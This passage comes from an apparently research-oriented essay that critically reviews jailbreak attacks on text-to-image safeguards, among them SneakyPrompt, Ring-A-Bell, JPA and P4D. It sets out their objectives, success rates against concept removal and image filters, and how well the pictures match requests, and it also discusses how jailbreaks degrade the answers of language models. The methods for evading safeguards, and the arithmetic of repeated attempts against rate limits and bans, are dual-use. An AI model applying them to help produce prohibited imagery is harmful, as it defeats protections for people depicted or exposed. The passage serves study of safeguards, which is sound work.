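This gives the attacker more control than FLIRT does. The attacker sets the category by choosing the pairs, and $E(p_t)$ represents the scene. But the formula adds scene and concept into one point and measures only the distance to it. A prompt that captures the food fight but loses the library can therefore come as close to that point as one that keeps the library and loses some of the food fight.

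Hsu and colleagues tested 95 prompts for nudity, with NudeNet as the judge, and 250 for violence, with Q16. They generated one picture per prompt. The safeguard in the results below is ESD, the concept-removal method from *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, with and without Stable Diffusion's image filter:

| Category and safeguard | Original prompts | Ring-A-Bell | Best of three versions |
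|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, none | 52.6% | 93.7% | 97.9% |
| Nudity, ESD | 12.6% | 35.8% | 55.8% |
| Nudity, ESD and image filter | 5.3% | 9.5% | 22.1% |
| Violence, ESD | 42.4% | 54.0% | 86.0% |
| Violence, ESD and image filter | 39.2% | 49.2% | 84.0% |

The last column counts a prompt as successful if any of three versions of the attack produced a flagged picture, so part of the increase comes from more tries. With both safeguards in place, the single version raised the number of successful nudity prompts from five to nine. For violence, Q16 flagged 42% of the pictures from the original prompts even after concept removal. Either the removal was poor or Q16 flagged many pictures that weren't violent, and these rates don't show which.

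A side experiment suggests that the pairs influence the kind of violence as well as the amount. The sets of 10 and 20 pairs concerned only blood, while the set of 30 included some about firearms and robbery. Going from 20 pairs to 30 lowered the success rate on seven of the eight models tested, including from 66% to 54% on ESD. Hsu and colleagues attribute the drop to Q16 detecting blood especially easily. An attacker who chose a direction by its success rate would therefore pick the blood-related one, even for a request that had nothing to do with blood.

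A picture can count toward these success rates without matching the original prompt. In the later 2026 tests of MIND, Ring-A-Bell's successful pictures had the lowest average CLIP similarity of any attack tested, which suggests a relatively weak match. Its results on commercial services also depended on people editing the prompts. On Midjourney, the nudity prompts needed an average of about 37 token changes each, so it's hard to attribute what the pictures showed to Ring-A-Bell's objective.

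### What "controllable" means in JPA

Ma, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking Prompt Attack*, also add a concept direction to the encoded request. They calculate the direction from pairs of opposite words, and the attack, JPA for short, solves

$$\max_{p_{adv}}\ \cos\big(E(p_{adv}),\ E(p_t)+\lambda\,\hat c\big)$$

The strength parameter $\lambda$ has the same function as $\eta$ in Ring-A-Bell. The main difference is that JPA keeps the whole original request and puts extra tokens in front of it, so the chef, the postman and the library are still named in the prompt.

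The paper's subtitle calls the attack "controllable", which refers to $\lambda$. Ma and colleagues say that this parameter lets them precisely control how strongly a concept such as nudity appears. The original request determines who is in the picture, what they are doing and where they are, and changing $\lambda$ doesn't alter those details.

Too high a value could even weaken the scene. Suppose that $E(p_t)$ and $\hat c$ have the same length and are at right angles. The cosine between the combined target and the original request is then

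$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}}$$

which is 0.71 at $\lambda=1$, 0.32 at $\lambda=3$ and 0.16 at $\lambda=6$. Real encodings won't fit these assumptions exactly, but the target always turns towards the concept as $\lambda$ grows.

The paper supports the claim about intensity with example pictures in which a higher $\lambda$ goes with more nudity. Its measurements across six values of $\lambda$ show no such pattern:

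| $\lambda$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 64.4% | 64.2% | 67.2% | 59.2% | 63.4% | 65.7% |
| FID | 133.3 | 133.5 | 131.1 | 137.6 | 135.5 | 136.6 |

With about 140 prompts, each success rate has a margin of error of around 8 points, so the differences could all be due to chance. The results don't refute the claim, because the ASR records only whether NudeNet detects nudity, not how extreme it is. A proper test would keep the seed fixed, change only $\lambda$, and ask people to rate the intensity and say whether the scene stayed the same.

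The main experiment tested 142 nudity prompts on versions of Stable Diffusion with various concept-removal methods, again using NudeNet to judge success. On ESD, the original prompts succeeded 10.6% of the time and JPA 67.2%. No whole number of successes out of 142 gives 67.2%, so the number of prompts tested must have varied. Prompts made with randomly chosen characters succeeded 38.0% of the time, which is about half of JPA's improvement, without using any concept direction. Extra tries might explain some of that gain. On Forget-Me-Not, another removal method, random characters did about as well as JPA, at 96.5% against 97.0%.

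A different comparison gives better evidence that the direction matters. Ma and colleagues replaced CLIP's text encoder in the attack with BERT, a language model trained without pictures. The success rate on ESD fell to 40.9%, close to that of random characters, and FID worsened from 131 to 161. The direction seems to help when the attacker calculates it in the kind of space the generator uses.

The original prompts, which came from the collection by Schramowski and colleagues, also contributed to the harm because many already implied unsafe content. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the attack is less effective with entirely safe prompts. For those, $\hat c$ would have to supply all of the prohibited content.

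### Similarity to the request

Yang, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *SneakyPrompt*, made similarity part of the definition of success. An adversarial prompt has to pass the filter, and its picture has to resemble what the blocked request would have produced. The program replaces the words most likely to trigger the filter, leaves the rest of the request alone, and learns from the reward

$$R=\begin{cases}\cos\big(E(p_t),\,V(M(p_{adv}))\big)&\text{if the picture gets through}\\[6pt]-\dfrac{q}{10\,Q}&\text{if the filter blocks it}\end{cases}$$

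$E$ and $V$ are CLIP's text and image encoders, and $M(p_{adv})$ is the image generated from the adversarial prompt. $q$ is the number of rounds so far and $Q$ is the maximum, so the penalty for a block grows as the search continues. The search can stop once the similarity reaches a threshold $\delta$.

This reward has a different gap from FLIRT's. It never checks whether the picture is harmful. The invented scores below are for four pictures that might come back from the request for the chef and the postman:

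| Picture | Harm score | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|---|
| The chef throws a pie at the postman in a library | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| The postman throws a pie at the chef in a library | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Schoolchildren throw spaghetti in a canteen | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| The chef and the postman stand in a library with the pie on a plate | 0.05 | 0.28 |

A search using the harm score would rank the picture of spaghetti higher. A search using a similarity threshold of 0.26 would reject that picture but could stop at the one of the untouched pie. Both searches would accept the picture with the roles reversed.

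The main experiment used 200 prompts on Stable Diffusion with its own image filter. Every search succeeded, after 9.5 queries on average. The paper calls its measure a bypass rate, but by its definition the picture must also keep the prohibited content. (The definition divides by the number of queries, which can't be right if the rate is 100% and most searches took several queries, so the rate must be per prompt.)

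Pictures made from the disguised requests had an average CLIP similarity of 0.289 with the original requests, compared with 0.298 for pictures made from the original requests with the filter switched off. This small difference is limited evidence that the disguise preserved the content, because the search chose its pictures by the same score. The disguise also left most of each request unchanged, and those words can keep the score high even if the replaced word's meaning is lost.

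SneakyPrompt's search didn't optimise FID directly, so FID provides a separate check on its pictures. Yang, Hui and colleagues compared them with 1,000 pictures from the unfiltered model and got an FID of 108. TextBugger, an older method for fooling text classifiers, had an FID of 166. Both attacks got every prompt through, but SneakyPrompt's pictures were much closer to the unfiltered ones as a group.

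#### The threshold sweep

Yang, Hui and colleagues repeated the experiment with similarity thresholds from 0.22 to 0.30. As the threshold rose, FID fell, meaning the pictures came closer to the unfiltered ones, but the searches needed more queries. The success rate on first use stayed the same, but the prompts worked less often when reused. Their explanation is that a picture closer to the request is also more likely to trigger the filter.

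The sweep therefore shows the conflict between evasion and similarity within a single attack. It also reaches the limit of how high the threshold can reasonably be set. At 0.30, the attack has to score slightly higher than the original requests did on average without a filter (0.298).

#### Using the same prompt again

For the re-use test, the researchers took prompts that had already worked and ran them with new random seeds. With Stable Diffusion's own filter, success fell from 100% to 69.35%. The results for other safeguards show that a prompt can keep passing while its pictures move away from the target:

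| Safeguard | First use | Re-use | FID, first use | FID, re-use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's image filter | 100% | 69.4% | 108 | 149 |
| List of forbidden words | 100% | 100% | 104 | 135 |
| Prompt classifier | 78.8% | 100% | 156 | 162 |
| Image classifier | 100% | 71.5% | 136 | 159 |
| DALL·E 2's own safeguards | 57.2% | 100% | 164 | 225 |

A prompt filter checks only the words, so a prompt that passed once will keep passing until someone changes the filter. An image filter checks a new picture with each seed and may block it. FID rose in every case, including the word list, where the success rate didn't change. The search had kept a picture that scored well with one seed, but pictures from other seeds weren't selected for their scores.

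FID rose most on DALL·E 2, from 164 to 225, although every prompt that had worked once worked again. Some of that increase may come from the number of pictures, since fewer prompts succeeded on DALL·E 2 and FID tends to be higher for small sets. Even so, an attacker who bought one of these prompts could not expect it to produce the original picture.

### Comparing text with text

SneakyPrompt needs a picture from the target for every score. An attacker can avoid this by comparing the encodings of the two prompts instead. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *MMA-Diffusion*, took this approach for the text half of an attack that works on both text and pictures. The text half looks for

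$$\max_{p_{adv}}\ \cos\big(E(p_t),\,E(p_{adv})\big)$$

while keeping sensitive words out of the adversarial prompt. This is the reverse of the untargeted attack that moves a prompt's encoding away from its original meaning. The published version, *MMA-Diffusion* (2024), contrasts the attack with earlier methods that make subtle changes to a prompt. Its own prompts are unrestricted, so they don't have to look like the request at all. The picture half of the attack adds small changes to an image to get past safeguards.

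If two prompts had identical encodings for every token, the generator would treat them identically and the attacker would lose nothing from the original request. In practice the match is approximate, and a single cosine similarity doesn't show which part of the request is missing. The formula also relies on the attacker's encoder resembling the target's.

An alternative version of SneakyPrompt rewarded similarity between the encoded prompts and ignored the picture. It needed 2.2 queries instead of 9.5 and still succeeded on first use 96.4% of the time, but its pictures matched less well, with FID rising from 108 to 149.

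MMA-Diffusion's successful pictures matched their requests well in the comparison with MIND, but few of its prompts produced a harmful picture on GPT-Image-2 on the first try. The encodings it matched evidently predicted poorly how GPT-Image-2 would interpret the prompts.

### Matching a model without safeguards

An attacker who can inspect a diffusion model can aim at the denoising process itself. Prompting4Debugging (P4D), which Chin and colleagues published in 2023, uses two models, one with a safeguard such as concept removal and one without. In the form that Hsu and colleagues give, P4D minimises

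$$\big\lVert\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,p_t,t)-\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,p_{adv},t)\big\rVert^2$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the unrestricted model's noise estimate and $\epsilon_{\theta'}$ is the safeguarded model's. At step $t$, both models receive the same partly denoised latent $z_t$, but the unrestricted model gets the original request $p_t$ and the safeguarded model gets the adversarial prompt. If their estimates agreed at every step, the two models would produce the same image from the same starting noise.

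P4D's objective constrains the image much more than a harm score or a cosine similarity does, because the noise estimate has a value for every position in the latent. If the unrestricted model would put the chef on the left and the bookshelves behind him, a perfect match would put them in the same places. It would also reproduce the unrestricted model's mistakes, such as showing the postman throwing the pie.

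A perfect match is unlikely because the attacker can change only the prompt and, as Hsu and colleagues point out, P4D uses one sampled time step rather than the sum over all of them. They also note that the attacker needs white-box access to the safeguarded model and a copy of the unrestricted one, and that the two must have similar designs. Someone who already has the unrestricted model could use it to generate the picture, so P4D is more useful for testing whether a safeguard has removed a concept than for obtaining a picture.

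UnlearnDiffAtk, another attack from 2023, does without the second model. It starts from a reference picture that shows the prohibited content. The program encodes the picture as a latent, adds random noise $\epsilon$ to get $z_t$, and looks for the prompt that best helps the safeguarded model identify the noise:

$$\min_{p_{adv}}\ \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\big\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,p_{adv},t)\big\rVert^2$$

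$\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}$ is the average over time steps and random noise. The loss is the same one developers use to train a diffusion model, except that the weights stay fixed and the prompt changes. In effect, the attack looks for a prompt that makes the safeguarded model good at restoring the reference picture.

A reference picture can specify things that words can't, such as a private person's face, so an attack that optimizes a prompt to match the picture could aim for instance-level control. But even the best caption for the picture may not reproduce it, because each generation starts from fresh noise and the caption may fit thousands of other pictures too. To show instance-level control, a study would have to compare the new pictures with the reference, then repeat the test with a different reference.

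Ma and colleagues compared both attacks with the ones described above. These are their results for nudity on ESD. The judge was NudeNet, and FID compares each attack's pictures with pictures that unfiltered Stable Diffusion made from the same kind of requests:

| Attack | ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | not reported |
| Random characters | 38.0% | 150 |
| SneakyPrompt | 42.0% | 155 |
| P4D | 45.9% | 170 |
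| UnlearnDiffAtk | 51.0% | 144 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 53.3% | 152 |
| JPA | 67.2% | 131 |

P4D has the worst FID in the table, even though it is the only attack that tries to reproduce an unrestricted model's denoising. The FID compares each attack's images with images from such a model. P4D also has a worse FID than Ring-A-Bell on all six safeguarded models in Ma and colleagues' results, although they say that P4D preserves the meaning of a request and Ring-A-Bell doesn't. A precise objective evidently doesn't guarantee a close match if the search can't come close to meeting that objective.

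The comparison is limited because Ma and colleagues ran the competing attacks themselves and had a reason to want JPA to do better. The success rates for violence are even less informative, because almost every picture from the attacks counted as a success, whatever scene it showed. On ESD, Q16 flagged 49% of the pictures from the original prompts, about 98% of those from P4D and 99% of those from UnlearnDiffAtk.

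### Rewriting with a language model

A language model can rewrite a request without a numerical search. Perception-Guided Jailbreak (PGJ), which Huang, Liang and colleagues published in 2024, asks a language model to replace an unsafe word with a safe phrase that describes something similar in appearance but different in meaning. If $w$ is the unsafe word and $s$ is the replacement, the two conditions are

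$$\text{sim}_{\text{visual}}(w,s)\ \text{is high},\qquad \text{sim}_{\text{text}}(w,s)\ \text{is low}$$

Visual similarity is how alike the two things look to a person, and text similarity is how close the words are in meaning. The attacker wants low text similarity to get past a prompt filter and high visual similarity to preserve the picture. The language model applies both conditions from its general knowledge, so the attacker doesn't need access to the generator while writing the prompt.

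PGJ should preserve a scene fairly well, since it changes only the unsafe words. The chef, the postman and the library can all stay in the prompt. The prohibited content is at risk because the generator may draw the safe phrase literally and produce something that only resembles what the attacker wanted. Whether a lookalike counts as harmful depends on the judge.

A rewriting attack also depends on which parts of a request the language model prioritises. Given a request for a food fight in a library, the model may tidy the sentence, add atmosphere or keep the fight and drop the library. PGJ's two conditions apply only to the replaced words and don't penalise changes elsewhere. An attacker could ask the language model to keep everything else, but would still have to check the picture to see whether this worked.

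Kharlapenko and colleagues measured a 96% success rate for PGJ on an open model, using PGJ's own definition of success. The best evidence of how well its images match the request is its average CLIP score in the *JANUS* comparison, which was close to SneakyPrompt's on Stable Diffusion XL. That average can't show how often PGJ produced the requested scene with the prohibited content still in it.

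## Why harmful output can come without control

An attack can keep producing prohibited pictures and still lose the requested scene, even if every part of the attack works as intended. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many different pictures count as harmful.
2. Safeguards block some of the ways of getting the requested picture.
3. A search that rewards harmful pictures for getting through will accept any picture that does.
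4. A successful search therefore needn't return the requested picture.

A judge such as Q16 takes only the image as input, so it can give the same score to an image of schoolchildren throwing spaghetti in a canteen and an image of a chef throwing a pie at a postman in a library.

Concept removal can block one way of producing a picture and leave another open. Hsu and colleagues designed Ring-A-Bell on the assumption that safeguards cut the link between a concept and its explicit wording but may miss less obvious links. In a harmless example from *Erasing with Precision* (2025), a prompt for a painting of a starry night still produced a picture in Van Gogh's style after a method called SPM had removed that style from the model. Someone who wanted a bicycle in Van Gogh's style would have recovered the style but not the bicycle, because the prompt produced a starry night.

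Suppose a search for the chef and the postman tries six prompts, which produce the pictures below. The scores are invented. The last column counts how many of four details each picture contains: a chef who throws something, a postman as the victim, a pie and a library.

| Picture | Gets through | Harm score | Details shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chef throws a pie at the postman in a library | No | 0.90 | 4 of 4 |
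| The postman throws a pie at the chef in a library | No | 0.90 | 2 of 4 |
| The chef throws a pie at a wall in a library | Yes | 0.40 | 3 of 4 |
| The chef and the postman stand in a library with the pie on a plate | Yes | 0.05 | 2 of 4 |
| Schoolchildren throw spaghetti in a canteen | Yes | 0.95 | 0 of 4 |
| A bowl of fruit | Yes | 0.01 | 0 of 4 |

A search that keeps the most harmful picture that passes the safeguards will keep the spaghetti, which has none of the requested details. If the search multiplied the harm score by the share of details shown, it would keep the chef throwing a pie at the wall (0.40 × 3/4 = 0.30). That picture is closer to the request but leaves out the postman. Rewarding a match changes which of the remaining pictures the search keeps, but the search still can't keep a picture that the safeguards block.

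The argument doesn't establish how often an attack produces harmful pictures that don't match the request. That depends on whether the safeguards block matching pictures more than other harmful ones. Suppose that without safeguards a generator returns 60 harmful pictures, of which 40 match the request. A filter that blocks half of the matches and half of the rest leaves 20 matches among 30 harmful pictures, so the share that matches stays at 67%. If the filter instead blocks 90% of the matches and half of the rest, 4 of the remaining 14 harmful pictures match, or 29%.

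Some evidence suggests that real safeguards are uneven in this way. SneakyPrompt's searches took more queries when they required a closer match. Li and colleagues tested six attacks on GPT-Image-2 and measured the CLIP similarity between each attack's pictures and the original requests. MMA-Diffusion got every prompt through and had the lowest similarity, 0.212. PGJ got the fewest through, 78%, and had the highest similarity, 0.252. The team's own attack doesn't fit the pattern, since it got 93% through with a similarity of 0.242, and six attacks are too few to establish a trend.

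### Word order and negation

A generator can also fail to depict the scene described because its text encoder represents the sentence poorly. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) describes Winoground, a test in which each example has two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order. CLIP-style models match the captions to the pictures only slightly better than chance. *ORCA* (2026) cites analyses that trace this weakness to CLIP's training objective, which rewards the model for matching captions and pictures that share content but not for encoding sentence structure.

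Poor results on Winoground don't prove that a generator will make the same mistakes. The title of *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) limits the problem to comparisons between text and pictures. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder's output for every token instead of making that comparison, and this output may still contain the information about who does what.

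Better evidence comes from changing only the encoder's output. *Improving Compositional Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generative Models via Enhanced Text Embeddings* (2024) reports that optimising CLIP's text embeddings improved composition in Stable Diffusion, although the denoising network stayed frozen. The network could evidently draw better compositions than it did from the original encodings. According to *TIE* (2026), encoder failures can make a requested thing disappear or attach a property to the wrong object. In the food fight, for example, the postman might vanish or be drawn wearing the chef's hat.

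Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX add a second text encoder, T5, which *ORCA* credits with preserving the structure that CLIP discards. Other systems plan the layout before they draw, but they too remain sensitive to wording. In *The Plan, Not the Decoder* (2026), planners' accuracy differed by up to 44 percentage points between descriptions of the same layout. The planners seemed biased towards placing the first-mentioned object in the top left corner.

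Image models handle negation poorly even in short prompts. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of prompts, one asking for something and the other ruling it out, as in "a desk without a lamp". Automated checks estimated how strongly the lamp appeared in each picture. The score is the difference between the two estimates, much like a steering effect for the lamp. A perfect generator would score 1. Three open models scored below 0.04, and GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image scored about 0.09.

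These scores understate how well the models did, because in many pairs the checks found too little of the object in either picture to classify the result. Depending on the model, 8% to 19% of pairs were clear failures, in which the object appeared under both prompts. The models almost never drew a lamp only when the prompt ruled it out.

*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in eleven models. Accuracy fell from 85.0% for prompts such as "a red cup" to 31.3% for prompts such as "a non-red cup", but hardly changed for relations such as "near" and "far from". For 41.5% of the statements that the models depicted incorrectly, the picture showed exactly what the prompt had ruled out.

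A better encoder may not be enough to fix negation. When Elfatairy and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 a text encoder trained to handle negation, its overall accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%, within the margin of error. The two versions also ran at different guidance scales, so they call the comparison suggestive rather than a test of cause. The evidence that encoders cause errors is therefore strong for who does what, but weaker for negation.

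All of these tests used ordinary prompts. These problems are plausibly worse for disguised prompts, since their wording is often further from the captions the encoder learned from, but this is an inference. An attacker who asks for a library with nobody else in it might get a crowd with or without a jailbreak.

### What concept removal does to the rest of the picture

Concept removal can damage parts of a scene that its developers meant to keep. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, tested five removal methods on Stable Diffusion. They removed a concept such as "cat", then asked for things that look similar, such as a tiger or a cheetah. A CLIP classifier checked whether the right thing appeared:

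| Method | Removed concept still appears | Similar concepts appear correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 85.0% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 65.9% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 66.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 64.3% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% |

UCE did little harm to the similar concepts, but the removed concept still appeared in two fifths of the pictures. The other methods removed the concept more often but lowered scores on the similar concepts by about 20 points. In another test, the researchers removed one member of a group, such as "goldfish", and asked for other members, such as koi. Receler cut accuracy on those from 92.1% to 36.7%. Removing one half of a familiar pair, such as "sun" from "sun and moon", lowered accuracy on the other half with every method, though only slightly with UCE.

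The pairs are the closest parallel to a food fight. If a developer removes food fights from a model, the model may also get worse at drawing pies, because pies appear so often in food fights. The attacker may then get an image of a chef throwing something unrecognisable.

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) looked at more detailed descriptions, such as "a small red wooden car", and tested six removal methods with 5,056 prompts. Before removal, Stable Diffusion drew about 92% of the concepts it was supposed to keep. Afterwards, it drew between 53% and 68%, depending on the method and the judge. Properties also moved to the wrong objects more often after removal. In one example, with "couch" removed, a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant produced a blue plant.

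The same study supports the premise that safeguards don't block every route. After the researchers removed a broad concept such as "vehicle", narrower ones such as "car" still appeared in more than 80% of cases across six categories.

It is less clear how far the damage spreads. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that removing "English Springer", a breed of dog, weakened closely related concepts but mostly spared distant ones. The exceptions were a bell cote (a small structure that holds a church bell) and an oboe, which the model had drawn correctly only about 60% of the time before the removal. Saha and colleagues also found more damage to concepts closer to the removed one, but the average losses they report seem too large to come only from closely related concepts. Their prompts specified up to three properties at once, and perhaps a weakened model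 fails on those sooner than on a prompt for a single object such as an oboe.

These controlled comparisons with the unaltered model are direct evidence that concept removal changes other content, but they used harmless prompts and versions of Stable Diffusion. It is reasonable to infer that the same damage spoils the scene in jailbreaks of similarly altered models. Such damage doesn't explain a lost scene on a service that relies only on filters.

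### Rewritten prompts

A service that rewrites prompts can change the scene before the prompt reaches the generator. The rewrite might turn the postman into "a man in uniform" or move the fight to a kitchen because pies are more common there. Li and colleagues list rewriting as one way a prompt filter can handle an unsafe request, but they don't measure how it affects the image.

The claim that rewriting causes lost control is therefore an inference from how the services work. The 44-point differences in *The Plan, Not the Decoder* make it more plausible, because they suggest that a rewrite can change the layout even when it keeps the meaning.

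DALL-E 3 returns the revised prompt along with the picture, so a researcher could test where details of a request are lost. They could count how many details survive in the revised prompt, then how many of those appear in the picture. The rewrite removed any detail missing from the revised prompt. If a detail is in the revised prompt but not in the picture, the generator or a later safeguard is responsible.

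### Different seeds

Direct evidence shows that a new seed can change whether a picture is harmful, but the evidence that it changes the scene is weaker. SneakyPrompt's pictures, as a group, differed more from an unfiltered model's when the prompts ran with new seeds, but that comparison doesn't show which individual pictures no longer included the chef or the library.

The choice of seed may have little effect on whether a picture is harmful. Retrying added little to the success of Li and colleagues' attack on GPT-Image-2 or on their six systems built from Stable Diffusion models and prompt filters. On those six systems, an average of 23.6% of prompts produced a harmful picture with one try and 29.2% with four, according to the MHSC classifier. A scene with several details could still vary more from seed to seed, because a new seed may keep a food fight but swap the chef and the postman.

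Gautam and colleagues removed this source of variation by using the same seed for both prompts in a pair wherever the generator allowed it.

### Harmless requests as a baseline

Before blaming a jailbreak for a wrong scene, a researcher needs to know how often the generator gets a similar harmless scene right. Elfatairy and colleagues' results are useful here because none of their prompts involved safeguards. Each prompt made one to four statements about what the picture must or must not show, for example that a backpack is above a parking meter. A picture counted as correct only if it showed every named object and satisfied every statement.

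| Statements in the prompt | Accuracy of the best model |
|---|---|
| One thing to show | 76.3% |
| One thing to avoid | 54.8% |
| Two things to show | 50.1% |
| Two to show and one to avoid | 17.9% |
| Two to show and two to avoid | 8.4% |

Even the best model got only half of the pictures right when the prompt asked for two things. If a jailbreak on that model produced a comparable scene 45% of the time, the attacker would have lost almost no control over the image. If the generator were normally right 95% of the time, the same 45% would mean losing more than half of that control.

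To put a number on this, let $m_0$ be the match rate for a harmless request and $m_J$ the match rate for the jailbreak. The share of control that the jailbreak costs is

$$\frac{m_0-m_J}{m_0}$$

The harmless request has to be as difficult as the harmful one. For the food fight, it could be a chef handing a pie to a postman in a library, which keeps the people, the object, the place and the direction of the action. A request for a red bicycle would be too easy and would make the jailbreak look more damaging than it is.

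The benchmark probably overstates the difficulty of realistic requests, because it includes arrangements few people would ask for, such as a backpack above a parking meter. It also left out OpenAI's and Google's models, which may do better. Gautam and colleagues found that GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image responded to negation 3.3 to 3.5 times as strongly as the open models did on identical prompts. Errors in automatic scoring are unlikely to explain the low accuracy, because on 600 pictures, Elfatairy and colleagues' detectors matched the majority judgment of three people slightly better than the people agreed with one another.

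### The jailbreak tax on language models

Researchers who study language models have already measured what a jailbreak costs. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, wanted to know whether the answers that jailbreaks produce are any good. That is hard to judge for dangerous questions, so they made language models refuse questions about biology or mathematics, used jailbreaks to get past the refusals, and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of accuracy lost:

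$$\text{JTax}=\frac{\text{BaseUtil}-\text{JailUtil}}{\text{BaseUtil}}$$

BaseUtil is the accuracy of the original model, which doesn't refuse. JailUtil is the accuracy under the jailbreak on the questions the model answered. The formula is the same as for images, but with correct answers in place of matching pictures.

The loss in accuracy ranged from almost nothing to 92%. PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, cut accuracy on school mathematics problems by up to 91%. An attack that put many example answers in the prompt mostly preserved accuracy. There was no clear link between how often an attack got an answer and how good the answers were.

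One experiment used Claude 3.5 Haiku's real safety training. The researchers reworded mathematics problems to be about topics such as bombs, which made the model refuse most of them. They used versions about unicorns and magic potions as the baseline, in case unusual subjects alone caused mistakes. PAIR and a related attack got answers to over 99% of the problems, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

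Nikolić and colleagues found that larger models lost at least as much accuracy as smaller ones when jailbroken. A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, which tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 with the most thinking time lost 7.7%. The strongest attack reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%.

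The choice of attacks may explain the disagreement. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 encode the question, and stronger models are better at recovering the original in full. An attack that rewrites the question can change its meaning, and a stronger model would then give a better answer to the wrong question. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of prompting for each jailbreak and kept the best result, which lowers the measured tax. They work for Anthropic, but their conclusion isn't flattering to the company, since they recommend that safety arguments not rely on jailbreaks making models worse.

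By analogy, an attack that rewrites an image request should lose more of the scene than one that keeps it intact, and some of the loss might disappear as generators improve. There are several reasons to doubt that the analogy holds:

- A mathematics problem has one right answer. A request for a food fight in a library has countless correct pictures, so small errors may not matter, or people may disagree about whether they do.
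- A language model can decode a disguised request and reason about it. A generator that relies on CLIP draws from whatever the encoder makes of the words. A commercial service with a language model in front of the generator may be closer to Zhu and colleagues' case.
- An image filter may be more likely to block a picture because it matches the request. In the mathematics tests, a right answer was no more likely to be blocked than a wrong one.

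The size of the tax also depends on the test. Llama 3.1 70B answered 79.2% of the biology questions correctly before any jailbreak. Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would still score about 25%, which means the tax could be at most 68%. An image generator is very unlikely to produce a chef, a postman and a library by chance, so guessing would not raise its score in the same way.

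### Attacks that keep the scene

The argument concludes only that a successful attack needn't keep the target, so it is consistent with some attacks reporting high similarity to the original request. JANUS, for example, had a higher average CLIP score than its competitors, and MIND kept most of its successes when Yang and colleagues required a minimum similarity. An attack that scores similarity drops one of the argument's premises, because it no longer accepts every harmful picture that gets through.

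These attacks show that evading a safeguard doesn't have to mean losing control over the image. If the safeguard fails to block a prompt that produces the requested scene, a search that rewards matching the request favors that prompt. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest the same for language models. The versions of their strongest attack that evaded the safeguard better didn't produce worse answers.

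A disguised prompt that stays similar to the original doesn't guarantee a picture that matches the request. Li and colleagues' attack requires the disguised prompt to stay close to the original in CLIP's embedding space. On the six Stable Diffusion systems, its pictures had an average similarity of 0.278 with the requests, compared with 0.242 on GPT-Image-2. Part of the gap may reflect how CLIP scores different generators' styles.

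### Trying until the right picture appears

An attacker with little control can also keep generating pictures until one matches the request. Suppose that 10% of attempts return a harmful picture and 20% of those match the request. Each attempt then has a 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the attacker needs 50 on average. The chance of at least one match is 64% after 50 attempts and reaches 95% after 149.

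This is a serious objection to treating a low match rate as protection. Someone could quickly look through fifty pictures and find the five or so that would be harmful.

The calculation is optimistic for the attacker in two ways. First, attempts usually aren't independent, as Li and colleagues' results for one and four pictures suggest. If half of all scenes had a 4% chance per attempt and the other half had none, the average chance would still be 2%, but half of the attackers would never succeed. Second, 20% is a high estimate of how many harmful pictures would match a detailed scene. If a harmful picture has a 50% chance of getting each of four details right, independently of the others, only 6.25% of harmful pictures will match, and the attacker will need an average of 160 attempts. A particular person's face would hardly ever appear by chance.

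A rate limit slows the attacker but doesn't change the chance that each attempt succeeds. At ten attempts a day, 50 attempts take five days. The limit matters most to someone who needs the picture quickly or wants many pictures.

An account ban can end the attempts before a match appears. If each attempt has a chance $m$ of giving a match and a separate chance $b$ of getting the account banned, the chance of a match before the ban is

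$$\frac{m}{m+b}$$

With $m$ at 2% and $b$ at 10%, that chance is one in six. An attacker who can open new accounts would need six on average, but the average number of attempts would still be 50. How well bans work therefore depends on how well the service can stop a banned person from opening another account. Li and colleagues note that monitoring could detect attacks that send repeated queries, but they don't test how well it works. Neither bans nor monitoring affects someone who runs an open model on their own computer.

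## How control changes the harm

A harmful picture that doesn't match the request is a failure for the attacker, but it can still hurt someone. Suppose an attacker wants a picture of their uncle in a food fight and gets strangers instead. The uncle is safe, but a person who opens the picture by accident and finds it upsetting is no better off because it shows strangers. How much the attacker's loss of control reduces the harm depends on what kind of harm it is:

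| Harm | Least control needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An unsuspecting user sees prohibited content | None | The user wanted no such picture, so the details hardly matter |
| Someone produces generic prohibited material | Category-level | Any picture of the right kind will do |
| Someone sexually abuses a real person's likeness | Category-level and instance-level | The person has to be recognisable, but the setting rarely matters |
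| Someone fakes a political event | Usually description-level and instance-level | A recognisable person has to appear to do a particular thing |

### Prohibited pictures from ordinary prompts

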